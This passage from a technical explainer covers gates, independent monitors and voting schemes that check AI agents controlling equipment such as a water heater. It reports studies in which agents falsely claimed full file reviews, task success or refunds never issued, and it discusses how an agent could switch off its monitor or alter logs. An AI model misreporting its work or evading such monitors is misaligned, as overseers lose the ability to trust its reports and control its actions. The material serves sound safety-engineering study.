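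The researchers then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot round an urban track. Over three runs, the network needed about one brief takeover per run, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The look-ahead was set to 0.6 seconds. A setting of 0.5 seconds had failed and one of 0.75 seconds had passed, so three good runs don't show that 0.6 seconds is safe. The switching software took 0.03 milliseconds on average, and never more than 4.13 milliseconds, of each 50-millisecond cycle.

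### Gates for language models

A command in ordinary language may contain no number to compare with a limit. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues built a gate called SafeGate for household robots that receive requests such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" (*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, 2026).

A language model first lists the hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and for the person concerned. The software then matches each hazard to a human-written template of the conditions that would prevent it. Using fixed rules, it rejects the task if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and refers the decision to a person if a hazard has no template or a critical fact is missing. Otherwise, it authorises the task and turns the templates into a contract, which states what must stay true throughout, what must be true before particular actions,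 and what must halt the robot.

The researchers tested SafeGate's decision stage on 230 written commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones. They compared it with two language models that judged the commands directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against safety constraints. SELP, RoboGuard and SafeGate all used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
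|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

The comparison favours SafeGate, but zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The researchers wrote both the templates and the benchmark, so hazards they didn't think of could be missing from both. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28 percent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate can resolve many of these by structured reasoning, but part of its efficiency may come from asking too little.

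In simulated homes, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard accepted 28. SELP accepted all 10 tasks that were dangerous because a fact was missing, such as what a bottle contained. The 30 tasks included no safe ones, so a gate that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. The results from a physical robot are only descriptive.

Schall (2026) tested a gate for process plants, the Autonomous Action Execution framework, in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*. A language model reads plant data and proposes actions, and deterministic software verifies and executes them. The verifier looks up each proposal on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing of its vessels, pipes, valves and sensors. It checks whether the device exists, whether a command can move it, whether the proposal is consistent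 with the position the device takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. It also applies a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

The tests used five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993. Schall gave the verifier 43 specially written proposals, and it caught every fault it was meant to cover. In a further 50 runs, language models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the conditions, and the verifier caught all the unsafe actions in the categories it covered. Schall also compared four versions of the system (B0 to B3) and found that each added component helped.

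The 10 to 70 percent range is a strong argument for a gate. The perfect catch rate is weaker evidence, because deterministic software should always catch a fault that its rules describe. A test on a real plant would have to measure how many dangerous proposals fall outside the rules.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Suppose the tank supplies taps through a valve that mixes in cold water, and the valve is out for repair. Water at 70 °C then reaches the taps and can scald someone within a second. The agent's commands to hold 70 °C all pass the gate, because its rules cover damage to the tank but not injury to people.

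SafeGate partly handles hazards that have no template, because its language model can name them and the gate then prompts a person. The gate's decision is deterministic, but it depends on the model's list of hazards. If the model misses a hazard, none of the rules that reject a task or prompt a person will apply, and the final rule authorises the task.

Designers can reduce the problem by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The system then rejects any command they didn't foresee. A permitted command can still be dangerous in a situation they didn't foresee, as with the mixing valve, so whoever takes equipment out of service should also have to review the agent's permissions.

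### Harmful sequences of permitted commands

A gate that checks one command at a time can approve every step of a dangerous sequence. For example, the agent might drain half the tank, close the valve, and then command full power at 75 °C. A gate that calculates for a full tank would approve each command, but with half the water, 160 seconds at full power would raise the temperature to about 82.6 °C. The gate has to use the current water level when it predicts the temperature.

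Wear is harder to catch because no single command brings the tank near a limit. Suppose mechanical switches connect the heater's elements in stages of 25 kW, and each switch is rated for 100,000 cycles. An agent that alternates between 0 and 25 kW every minute stays within the rate limit, but it puts a switch through 720 cycles a day and reaches that rating in about 139 days. Worn contacts can weld together, which would leave that stage stuck on. A cap on switching operations per hour would prevent this, provided the gate keeps its count when it restarts.

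SafeGate handles sequences of actions by simulating the whole plan before the robot moves and checking its contract at every step. During execution, it checks again before and after each action. Once it halts the robot, it rejects all later actions, so the planner can't continue after a violation. This works for a short household task with a known end. The tank's agent runs for months, so its gate needs to keep running totals and update a prediction with each command.

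### When the gate itself fails

If the agent can reach the heater only through the gate, a gate crash blocks all of the agent's commands. The last decision then expires and the baseline controller takes over. But in the tank, the gate and the baseline controller both run in the PLC, so if the PLC hangs, both stop and the two-second watchdog is the only remaining protection.

Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and its safety software, a monitor and a baseline controller, in separate virtual machines on one chip. Only the network's machine had internet access, and the two machines exchanged data through two one-way buffers. A crash or intrusion on the network's side therefore couldn't overwrite the safety software, but a chip failure would stop both.

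A failed gate should not block every command to equipment that needs action to stay safe. If the exothermic reactor's gate fails, ordinary commands should stop, but someone must still be able to shut off the feed and turn the cooling up to full. These few emergency actions need a path that bypasses the gate. Nothing will check them, so each one has to be safe whenever anyone might use it. Turning off the tank's heater meets that requirement, but draining the tank does not because it could expose the heating element while it is still hot.

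A gate can also fail by accepting everything, and nobody would notice until a bad command arrived. The PLC can check for this by regularly sending the gate a test command, such as a setpoint of 95 °C, and raising an alarm if the gate accepts it. The test command must not be able to reach the real heater.

### False readings

All the rules that depend on temperature fail together if the temperature reading is wrong. If the tank's probe reads 20 °C low and the water is at 77 °C, the gate predicts that full power will heat the water to only 60.8 °C, and accepts the order. The barrier would allow 96 kW. The baseline controller is no safer, since it uses the same probe.

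Nesti and colleagues leave sensor faults out of their design and recommend a separate module to detect them. The problem is greater for agents that rely on cameras and AI models to recognise what is around them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and gaps in what a system can observe carry over into the symbolic descriptions that its safety checks use. For example, a gate can correctly enforce a rule about keeping away from people and still let a robot hit someone if the camera software has labelled that person as furniture.

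The safety instrumented system (SIS) would still protect the tank from overheating, but few other hazards have their own second sensor and hard-wired trip. For the rest, something has to check the agent's readings and claims against separate evidence before the gate relies on them.

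## How can an independent monitor spot an inconsistent agent?

Suppose the tank's agent reports that the water is at 60 °C, that it plans to heat gently, and that it has set the heater to 20 kW. Any of these claims could be false, so the monitor checks them against the gate's records, a second temperature probe and a power meter.

### Four inconsistencies

| Inconsistency | Example in the tank | Check |
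|---|---|---|
| The plan contradicts the command | The plan is to hold 10 kW, but the command is for 100 kW | Compare the planned power with the command at the gate |
| The agent's belief contradicts a sensor | The agent gives the temperature as 60 °C, but a separate probe reads 75 °C | Compare the stated temperature with the monitor's own probe |
| Repeated answers differ | Given identical readings, the agent chooses 10 kW, then 80 kW, then 0 kW | Ask several times and compare the answers |
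| A reported action did not happen | The agent reports that the heater is off, but it is drawing 20 kW | Compare the report with the power meter |

Software can check a plan only if the plan has a fixed format, such as one with fields for the device, power, duration and expected final temperature. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a rule-based verifier for software agents that matches each declared step to an executed action and requires the steps to happen in order. Order also matters for the tank, because an agent that plans to refill it and then heat it could damage the heating element by heating first. The agent may have good reasons to change its plan, but it should submit the new one before acting on it. Comparing actions with the plan can't catch a bad plan that the agent follows exactly.

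The temperature check needs a tolerance. At full power the water warms by 1.4 °C in a minute, so an agent using a minute-old reading will be off by 1.4 °C even if it is working correctly. A tolerance of 2 °C covers that and a small probe error. If the agent's figure matches the PLC's probe but not the monitor's, one of the probes is probably faulty.

### Does the heat add up?

An energy balance checks the agent's log against the water itself. Ignoring heat losses, the water should warm each minute by

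60 × heater power ÷ (mass of water × 4.19).

If the log gives a heater power of 20 kW, a full tank should warm by 60 × 20 ÷ (1,000 × 4.19), or about 0.3 °C per minute. Suppose the probe shows a rise of 1.4 °C per minute instead. There are three likely explanations:

- The log is false. The agent ordered 100 kW and recorded 20 kW.
- The agent has a wrong belief about the tank. At 20 kW, 200 kg of water would warm this fast, so the tank may be four-fifths empty.
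- The heater is faulty. The agent ordered 20 kW, but a switch has stuck and the heater is running at full power.

The power meter and the gate's record of commands can distinguish the three cases. If the meter reads 20 kW, someone should check the water level. If it reads 100 kW, the gate's record shows whether the agent ordered that much. But the monitor can call for the heater to be shut off before anyone finds the cause, because the water is heating too fast in all three cases.

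The monitor's estimate of the heater's power must also account for hot water leaving the tank. If people draw 5 litres a minute at 70 °C and water at 10 °C replaces it, the tank loses about 21 kW, so a heater running at 41 kW would appear to be running at 20 kW. The monitor therefore needs a flow meter as well, or it has to wait until the taps are closed.

Small discrepancies take longer to find. If each temperature reading can be off by 0.2 °C, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.4 °C. Over one minute, that could hide an error of up to 28 kW in the logged power, but over five minutes it could hide only about 6 kW. The 80 kW discrepancy in the example shows up within a minute.

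The balance also can't detect a probe that always reads 20 °C low, because the temperature rise it reports would still be correct. Comparing two probes would catch that error. A probe stuck at 70 °C may match a second probe for hours while the tank holds its temperature, but the balance detects it soon after the heater starts warming the water.

### Reports of work that was never done

Agents often misreport their own work, even without pressure to do so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit. It compared each agent's final report with a record of what the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

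Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either reported a full review or didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A language model classified the reports, so the 80.4 percent figure is less certain than the 67.9 percent. The tasks also involved no equipment, so neither figure predicts how often the tank's agent would file a false report.

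Similar errors occur with simulated robots. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), four models controlled a household robot. When asked to swap a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 failed in about a quarter of its 306 attempts but reported success every time. The researchers used a heavily compressed version of the model, which may have worsened its performance. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success in some failed trials.

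The robot's software saved each report to a memory that the model could consult in later attempts, so a false report of success could mislead it. Shaji and colleagues recommend an external check before anything enters this memory. The tank's log should likewise record the measured power beside the power the agent reports.

A second language model that only reads the agent's messages is a poor substitute for a meter. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that the database showed had not happened. The rate was 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani considers this promising but not conclusive evidence for independent checks, because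 only the telecom tasks allowed them.

Advani also tested five language models as judges of whether the agent had finished the task. AUROC, the usual score for such detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. None of the judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident wording misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks. The tank's monitor can read the meter, so it doesn't need a language model judge or a classifier.

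### Asking the same question again

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belonged together if each implied the other. The simplest version of the score uses the share p of answers in each group:

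semantic entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)

Suppose the monitor asks the agent ten times how much power the heater needs. If every answer means 10 kW, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If six answers mean 10 kW, three mean 80 kW and one means off, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. The tank's commands are numbers, so the monitor could group powers within 5 kW of each other.

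Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version that didn't take meaning into account. They warned that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

Semantic entropy is poor at detecting errors that a model repeats consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones, which is about as good as guessing. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, so they look reliable. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors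 but about as many repeated ones. Checking answers with a different model can sometimes help, because it often doesn't repeat the same error.

The tank's agent could easily repeat an error. If its instructions wrongly give the tank's capacity as 2,000 kg, every sample will use that figure and may give the same excessive power setting.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) repeated whole agent runs, including searches and other tool calls. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each. Depending on the model, they were right on 82 to 87 percent of the questions where they used at most two different sequences of actions, but on only 41 to 65 percent of those where they used four or more. Some of that gap arose because hard questions produce both more variation and more errors. On 5.5 to 10 percent of all questions, a model behaved consistently but answered wrongly. These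 cases made up 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25 percent of Llama 3.1's, so repeating runs may miss a larger share of a steadier model's mistakes.

When an agent controls equipment, the monitor has to compare the values in the agent's commands across runs, as well as the actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that agents are more consistent in the tools they choose than in the values they set. For example, ten runs could all call the tool that sets the heater power, but with values from 10 to 100 kW.

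Commands from the repeated runs must not reach the real heater, and each run needs the same saved readings, or changes in the water will look like inconsistency. At 34 seconds each, the average on the dual-heater rig, ten runs in sequence would take almost six minutes. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a method that needs 41 percent fewer samples on average, but that still leaves about six runs. The tank's monitor could do the runs in parallel, and only when the agent orders a large increase in power.

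### What independence requires

A monitor adds little protection if the same fault misleads or stops both the agent and the monitor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together.

| Shared part | How one fault defeats both | Arrangement for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A probe that reads low misleads both | The monitor has its own temperature probe and power meter |
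| Model | Both misread the situation in the same way | The monitor uses fixed physical rules, or a different model where it needs one |
| Computer | One crash stops both | The monitor runs on a small separate controller |
| Power | One blown fuse stops both | The monitor has its own supply |
| Credentials | An agent, or someone who has taken over its account, can switch off the monitor | The agent's account has no access to the monitor |
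| Logs | The agent can change the evidence | The gate and meter write records that the agent can't edit |

Separate parts can still share a weakness. Two probes in the same metal sleeve will both lag if limescale builds up on it, and a technician with a badly calibrated thermometer can misadjust both on the same visit. The monitor also shouldn't use the SIS's probe, because one bad probe could then disable two layers of protection.

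Nowaczyk argues for separating the component that proposes actions from the one that judges them, and for making the judge deterministic. In physical systems, he wants certified monitors to enforce the hard limits regardless of what the planner outputs. He gives no test results, but Advani found that the judges that relied on the agent's wording performed badly, which supports part of his argument.

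### A monitor that can only stop things

The tank's monitor should have two outputs, one that hands control to the PLC's baseline controller and one that cuts the heater's power. It should not be able to command 40 kW, change a setpoint or turn the heater back on.

Restricting the monitor to two outputs limits the damage it can do if it is faulty. If it could issue ordinary commands, a bug in it could overheat the tank, and it would need a monitor of its own. It could also counteract the agent, with one raising the power and the other lowering it. With only two outputs, the worst a bug can do is trigger an unnecessary fallback, and an intruder who gains control of the monitor can interrupt heating but can't add heat. An interruption is still serious if the tank supplies a hospital, so the baseline controller should be the usual fallback.

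A monitor can also fail by never raising an alarm, which looks the same as normal operation. The monitor should therefore send the PLC a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, nothing is checking the agent any more, so the PLC should switch to the baseline controller, but it doesn't need to cut the heater's power.

Like the gate, the monitor needs a regular test. Once a day, the PLC can take control from the agent and feed the monitor a recorded fault, such as a log that shows 20 kW while the water warms by 1.4 °C per minute. If the monitor doesn't raise an alarm within two minutes, the PLC keeps control until someone repairs the monitor. The PLC has to block the monitor's outputs during the test, then restore them and confirm that they work.

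### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if bad decisions are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 95 percent of bad decisions but also flags 1 percent of good ones. In a million decisions:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are good, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 percent) are real. At one decision a minute, the tank would have about one real alarm a week and 14 false alarms a day, which is far too many false alarms for each alarm to shut the heater down.

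A real resampling check could do much worse. Mehta's best warning signs caught 54 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and 64 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But judging from the published figures, they also flagged roughly 8 percent of Gemini's right answers and 46 percent of Claude's. If one decision in 10,000 were bad, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real, even at the Gemini rates.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, and the monitor acts only when both checks agree. In a million decisions, both flag about 90 bad decisions and 100 good ones, so almost half of the alarms are real. But if the second check also flags half of the good decisions that the first one flagged, there are about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of alarms are real. Two language models reading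 the same message could easily share such mistakes. Requiring agreement also lowers detection from 95 to about 90 percent.

Physical evidence is usually a better second check, because a sensor isn't affected by the agent's wording. If the energy balance wrongly flags one good decision in 10,000, independently of the first check, requiring both checks to flag a decision leaves about one false alarm in a million decisions. But the energy balance is slower. It needs about a minute of heating, whereas the monitor can detect a mismatch between plan and command before the heater changes. A half-full tank at 75 °C reaches the SIS trip 105 seconds after full power begins, so the monitor can't wait for several minutes of data.

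Graded responses let the monitor act early without shutting the heater down each time:

| Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and command differ, or repeated answers disagree | Block any increase in power and request a new decision | Slower heating for a minute or so |
| Several such alarms within ten minutes | Hand control to the baseline controller | Some lost efficiency |
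| The meter or energy balance shows far more heat than the agent ordered | Cut the heater's power | The water cools until someone checks the heater |

The gate's regular retest covers a heater that is already at full power. Strong physical evidence should trigger a shutdown without waiting for the other checks to agree. The right threshold for a shutdown also depends on the machine. A robot arm that can pause without harm should stop at the first sign that a person might be in its path, even if most of those stops are unnecessary.

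### A forecast as the monitor

A monitor can also predict what a proposed action would do. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from Secure Water Treatment, an experimental plant used in security research. A forecasting model, TimesFM, predicted the water level in one tank. If the forecast exceeded the critical limit of 1,000 mm, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The software rejected proposals outside fixed limits, subtracted each remaining proposal's effect from the forecast, and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak water level.

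The researchers ran 15 trials with three simulated attack patterns. They report that the system prevented a breach in five trials, or 33.3 percent, compared with four and two for versions that used two other forecasting networks, an LSTM and a TCN. But many of the forecasts never reached 1,000 mm, so there was no breach to prevent. Counting only the forecast breaches gives a different picture:

| Forecaster | Forecast breaches | Prevented | Not prevented |
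|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Each version faced only the breaches that its own forecaster predicted, and the LSTM predicted lower peaks, so its perfect record doesn't make it the best choice. The researchers also didn't test the actions in a plant. They scored each action on the same adjusted forecast that the software had used to choose it, so the test can't show whether the forecasts were right.

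In its three failures, the TimesFM version chose the best option available, a drain that still left the forecast peak at 1,055 to 1,141 mm. A fail-safe version would call for a safe state whenever no proposal kept the level below the limit, for example by stopping the feed pumps, which the plant's manual lists as a response to a rising level.

Gopali and colleagues also report that the system never carried out a physically invalid action. The language model sometimes proposed adding water to the overfull tank, and the researchers credit the forecaster with blocking this, although a fixed rule against adding water would have been enough. The software rejected 16 of 24 proposals, but it could choose only one of every three, and the researchers don't say how many of the 16 were dangerous.

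The forecaster and the language model both relied on the same level sensor, and two of the three attack patterns represented false sensor readings. If the sensor reads high while the real level is normal, the system would drain the tank unnecessarily, and this would count as a success under its own forecast. Detecting the false reading would require a second level sensor or a comparison of inflow and outflow.

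## Does requiring several agents to agree make actions safer?

Suppose three agents run the tank instead of one. Each receives the same readings every minute and proposes a heater power, and the PLC acts only when enough of them agree. Voting can block one agent's error, but not an error that most of them share.

### Two votes to heat, one to stop

Under a one-of-two rule, the PLC acts if either of two agents calls for the action. Under two-of-two, both must call for it, and under two-of-three, any two are enough.

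For the table, suppose each agent calls for a dangerous amount of heat in 1 percent of its decisions and wrongly withholds heat or replies too late in another 2 percent. Suppose also that the agents' errors are independent and, as the worst case, that any two dangerous answers count as agreement.

| Rule for heating | Dangerous heating | Per day | Needed heat refused | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
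| One agent alone | 1% | 14 | 2% | 29 |
| One of two | 2% | 29 | 0.04% | 0.6 |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 0.14 (one a week) | 4% | 57 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.4 (three a week) | 0.12% | 1.7 |

Requiring two agents to agree before turning on the heat gives the best protection against overheating, but it withholds needed heat about twice as often as relying on one agent, since either agent can block the action. Adding a third agent and requiring any two to agree almost eliminates these refusals, and dangerous heating stays rare.

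The tank should need two votes to raise the power but only one to lower it. If stopping also took two votes, an agent that correctly spotted a danger couldn't act on it alone. Engineers' drawings usually count the votes needed to shut down, so a two-of-two rule for heating appears on them as a one-of-two shutdown.

Giving each of three agents a veto blocks more actions unnecessarily. If each agent independently wrongly objects 2 percent of the time, at least one does so in 5.9 percent of decisions, or about 85 times a day. A single objection should therefore do no more than block an increase for one minute, as the monitor's weaker alarms do.

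The directions are reversed for the exothermic reactor, where more cooling is safer. One agent should be able to increase the cooling, but two should have to agree to reduce it.

Voting also takes longer. A two-of-two vote has to wait for the slower reply, while a two-of-three vote can finish when two matching replies arrive. This helps with an occasional slow reply, but if all three agents use the same provider, an outage there will delay them all.

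### Comparing numbers

Agents rarely propose the same power, so the PLC needs a way to combine their proposals. Suppose the three proposals are 20, 22 and 95 kW. Their average is 45.7 kW, more than twice what either of the first two agents proposed. The median, or middle value, is 22 kW. With 10 kW escaping to the surroundings, 22 kW warms a full tank by about 0.17 °C per minute, and 45.7 kW warms it by about 0.51 °C per minute.

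When three agents each propose a number, one faulty agent can shift the average by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the other two proposals. Two faulty agents can still shift the median. If the working agent proposes 20 kW and the faulty ones propose 90 and 95 kW, the median is 90 kW.

The PLC should also check that a second proposal is within, say, 5 kW of the median. Proposals of 5, 45 and 95 kW have a median of 45 kW, even though the closest two are 40 kW apart.

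If a command contains several numbers, taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that no agent proposed. Suppose a burner needs 1.5 units of air for each unit of fuel. Two good agents propose 40 units of fuel with 60 of air, and 60 of fuel with 90 of air. A faulty one proposes 70 of fuel with 50 of air. The medians are 60 of fuel and 60 of air, which is too little air to burn all the fuel. The voter should compare whole commands and choose one of the proposals.

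### The effect of shared errors

If two agents each err dangerously 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both err in the same decision is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose that 30 percent of each agent's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a wrong tank capacity in their instructions. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta), and the chance that both err becomes

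β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)² = 0.003 + 0.000049 ≈ 0.3 percent.

For the tank, that means about four dangerous agreements a day instead of one a week. A single agent would make 14 dangerous errors a day, so adding a second still helps, but it reduces them about threefold instead of a hundredfold.

Almost all of the 0.3 percent comes from the shared causes. If ten agents all had to agree and the same causes affected all ten, the figure would still be 0.3 percent. Halving the shared causes would roughly halve it. Money would therefore be better spent on a second source for the tank's capacity than on a fourth agent.

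The 30 percent is an assumption, and the whole case for voting depends on the real figure.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers debated a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made them cheap to write.

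Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

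Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Shared faults appeared across both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, leading different people to make the same mistakes.

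The result drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the students, working without a prescribed development process, had written their programs casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

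Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested. UCLA's specification was longer partly because it set out the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. The UCLA study hadn't tested for such shared failures. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later did so with 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

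The reply is convincing on independence, but its figures also show that voting helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three voting programs on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1 in a million. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent. Voting therefore brings a real improvement, but far less than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

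Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, raised an objection that matters more for equipment than it did for the interceptor. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority makes similar errors, because the voter finds no majority if the errors differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an interceptor or an airliner's flight controls. But the tank can switch to its baseline controller when the agents disagree, so it loses only some efficiency, and the danger is limited to cases where they agree on a wrong answer.

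Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing alone cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

### Two frozen sensors against one that worked

Duplicating hardware usually works better. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA group's study, attributes this to parts failing independently as they wear out, while design faults can't be assumed to be independent. But weather or maintenance can disable several working hardware parts at once.

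On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people, took off from Bilbao in the rain. The plane had three sensors measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two of them froze during the climb and kept reporting about 4.5 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

The aircraft's computers push the nose down if that angle gets close to a stall. The maximum permitted angle decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and near 31,000 feet it fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, this protection took over at once and the aircraft began to descend, reaching about 4,000 feet per minute. The protection overrode much of the co-pilot's attempt to raise the nose. The commander pulled his stick fully back and levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet, then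 had to keep pulling to hold it there.

The third sensor was working throughout, but the computers used only the first two in their calculations as long as those two passed a comparison with the average of all three. The two frozen sensors passed because they agreed with each other, so the calculation that started the descent did not use the third sensor's correct reading. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the third sensor because it differed too much from the others.

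The fault message in the cockpit also pointed to the third sensor. The crew switched off its data unit, which changed nothing, and switched it on again. Technicians on the ground, who had all three readings, suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the data unit for one of those two sensors. The flight controls changed to a simpler mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally and landed safely.

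Airbus's emergency procedure was to switch off two of the three units, which disables the protection no matter which sensors are wrong. The European regulator, EASA, made the procedure compulsory, and a similar EASA directive, *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), covered the larger A330 and A340.

Investigators found no dirt, damage or defect that explained the blockage. In an earlier case near Perpignan, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, water from a rinse three days before had entered two of these sensors, frozen in flight and blocked them.

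A check that doesn't rely on voting might have given a warning on flight 1829. Both frozen readings had stayed constant for roughly seven minutes of climbing, while a working sensor's reading would have changed at least slightly. The monitor's energy balance provides this kind of check on the tank.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Pairs of models matched 60 percent of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent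 expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Buying three of the best models from three companies therefore gives less independence than it seems to. Buyers also can't see some of the connections between models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

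The 60 percent differs from the β in the earlier calculation because it covers only cases where both models are wrong, while β also depends on how often that happens. The models were also answering exam questions, not controlling equipment. But the finding means that when two agents are wrong together, a voter often won't detect a disagreement.

A group's majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't reveal which one. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The paper attributes the result to correlated errors, though weaker models outvoting the strongest probably contributed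 too.

Closely related models can dominate a vote through their numbers. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes n related models are worth when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent votes, yet in a simple count they outvote four unrelated models. *Hidden Clones* proposes having each family of models settle on one answer, then giving each family one vote. This helps when families differ in size and each is usually right.

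### A panel of reviewers for cloud computing

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a voting system around these problems. It concerns cloud infrastructure, where an agent might delete backups or open a database to the internet, and nobody has tested it on physical equipment. A proposed change goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must remain true afterwards, and a record of the evidence behind it.
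2. The system scores the possible harm by the change's worst feature, such as being irreversible. Thin or outdated evidence raises the score.
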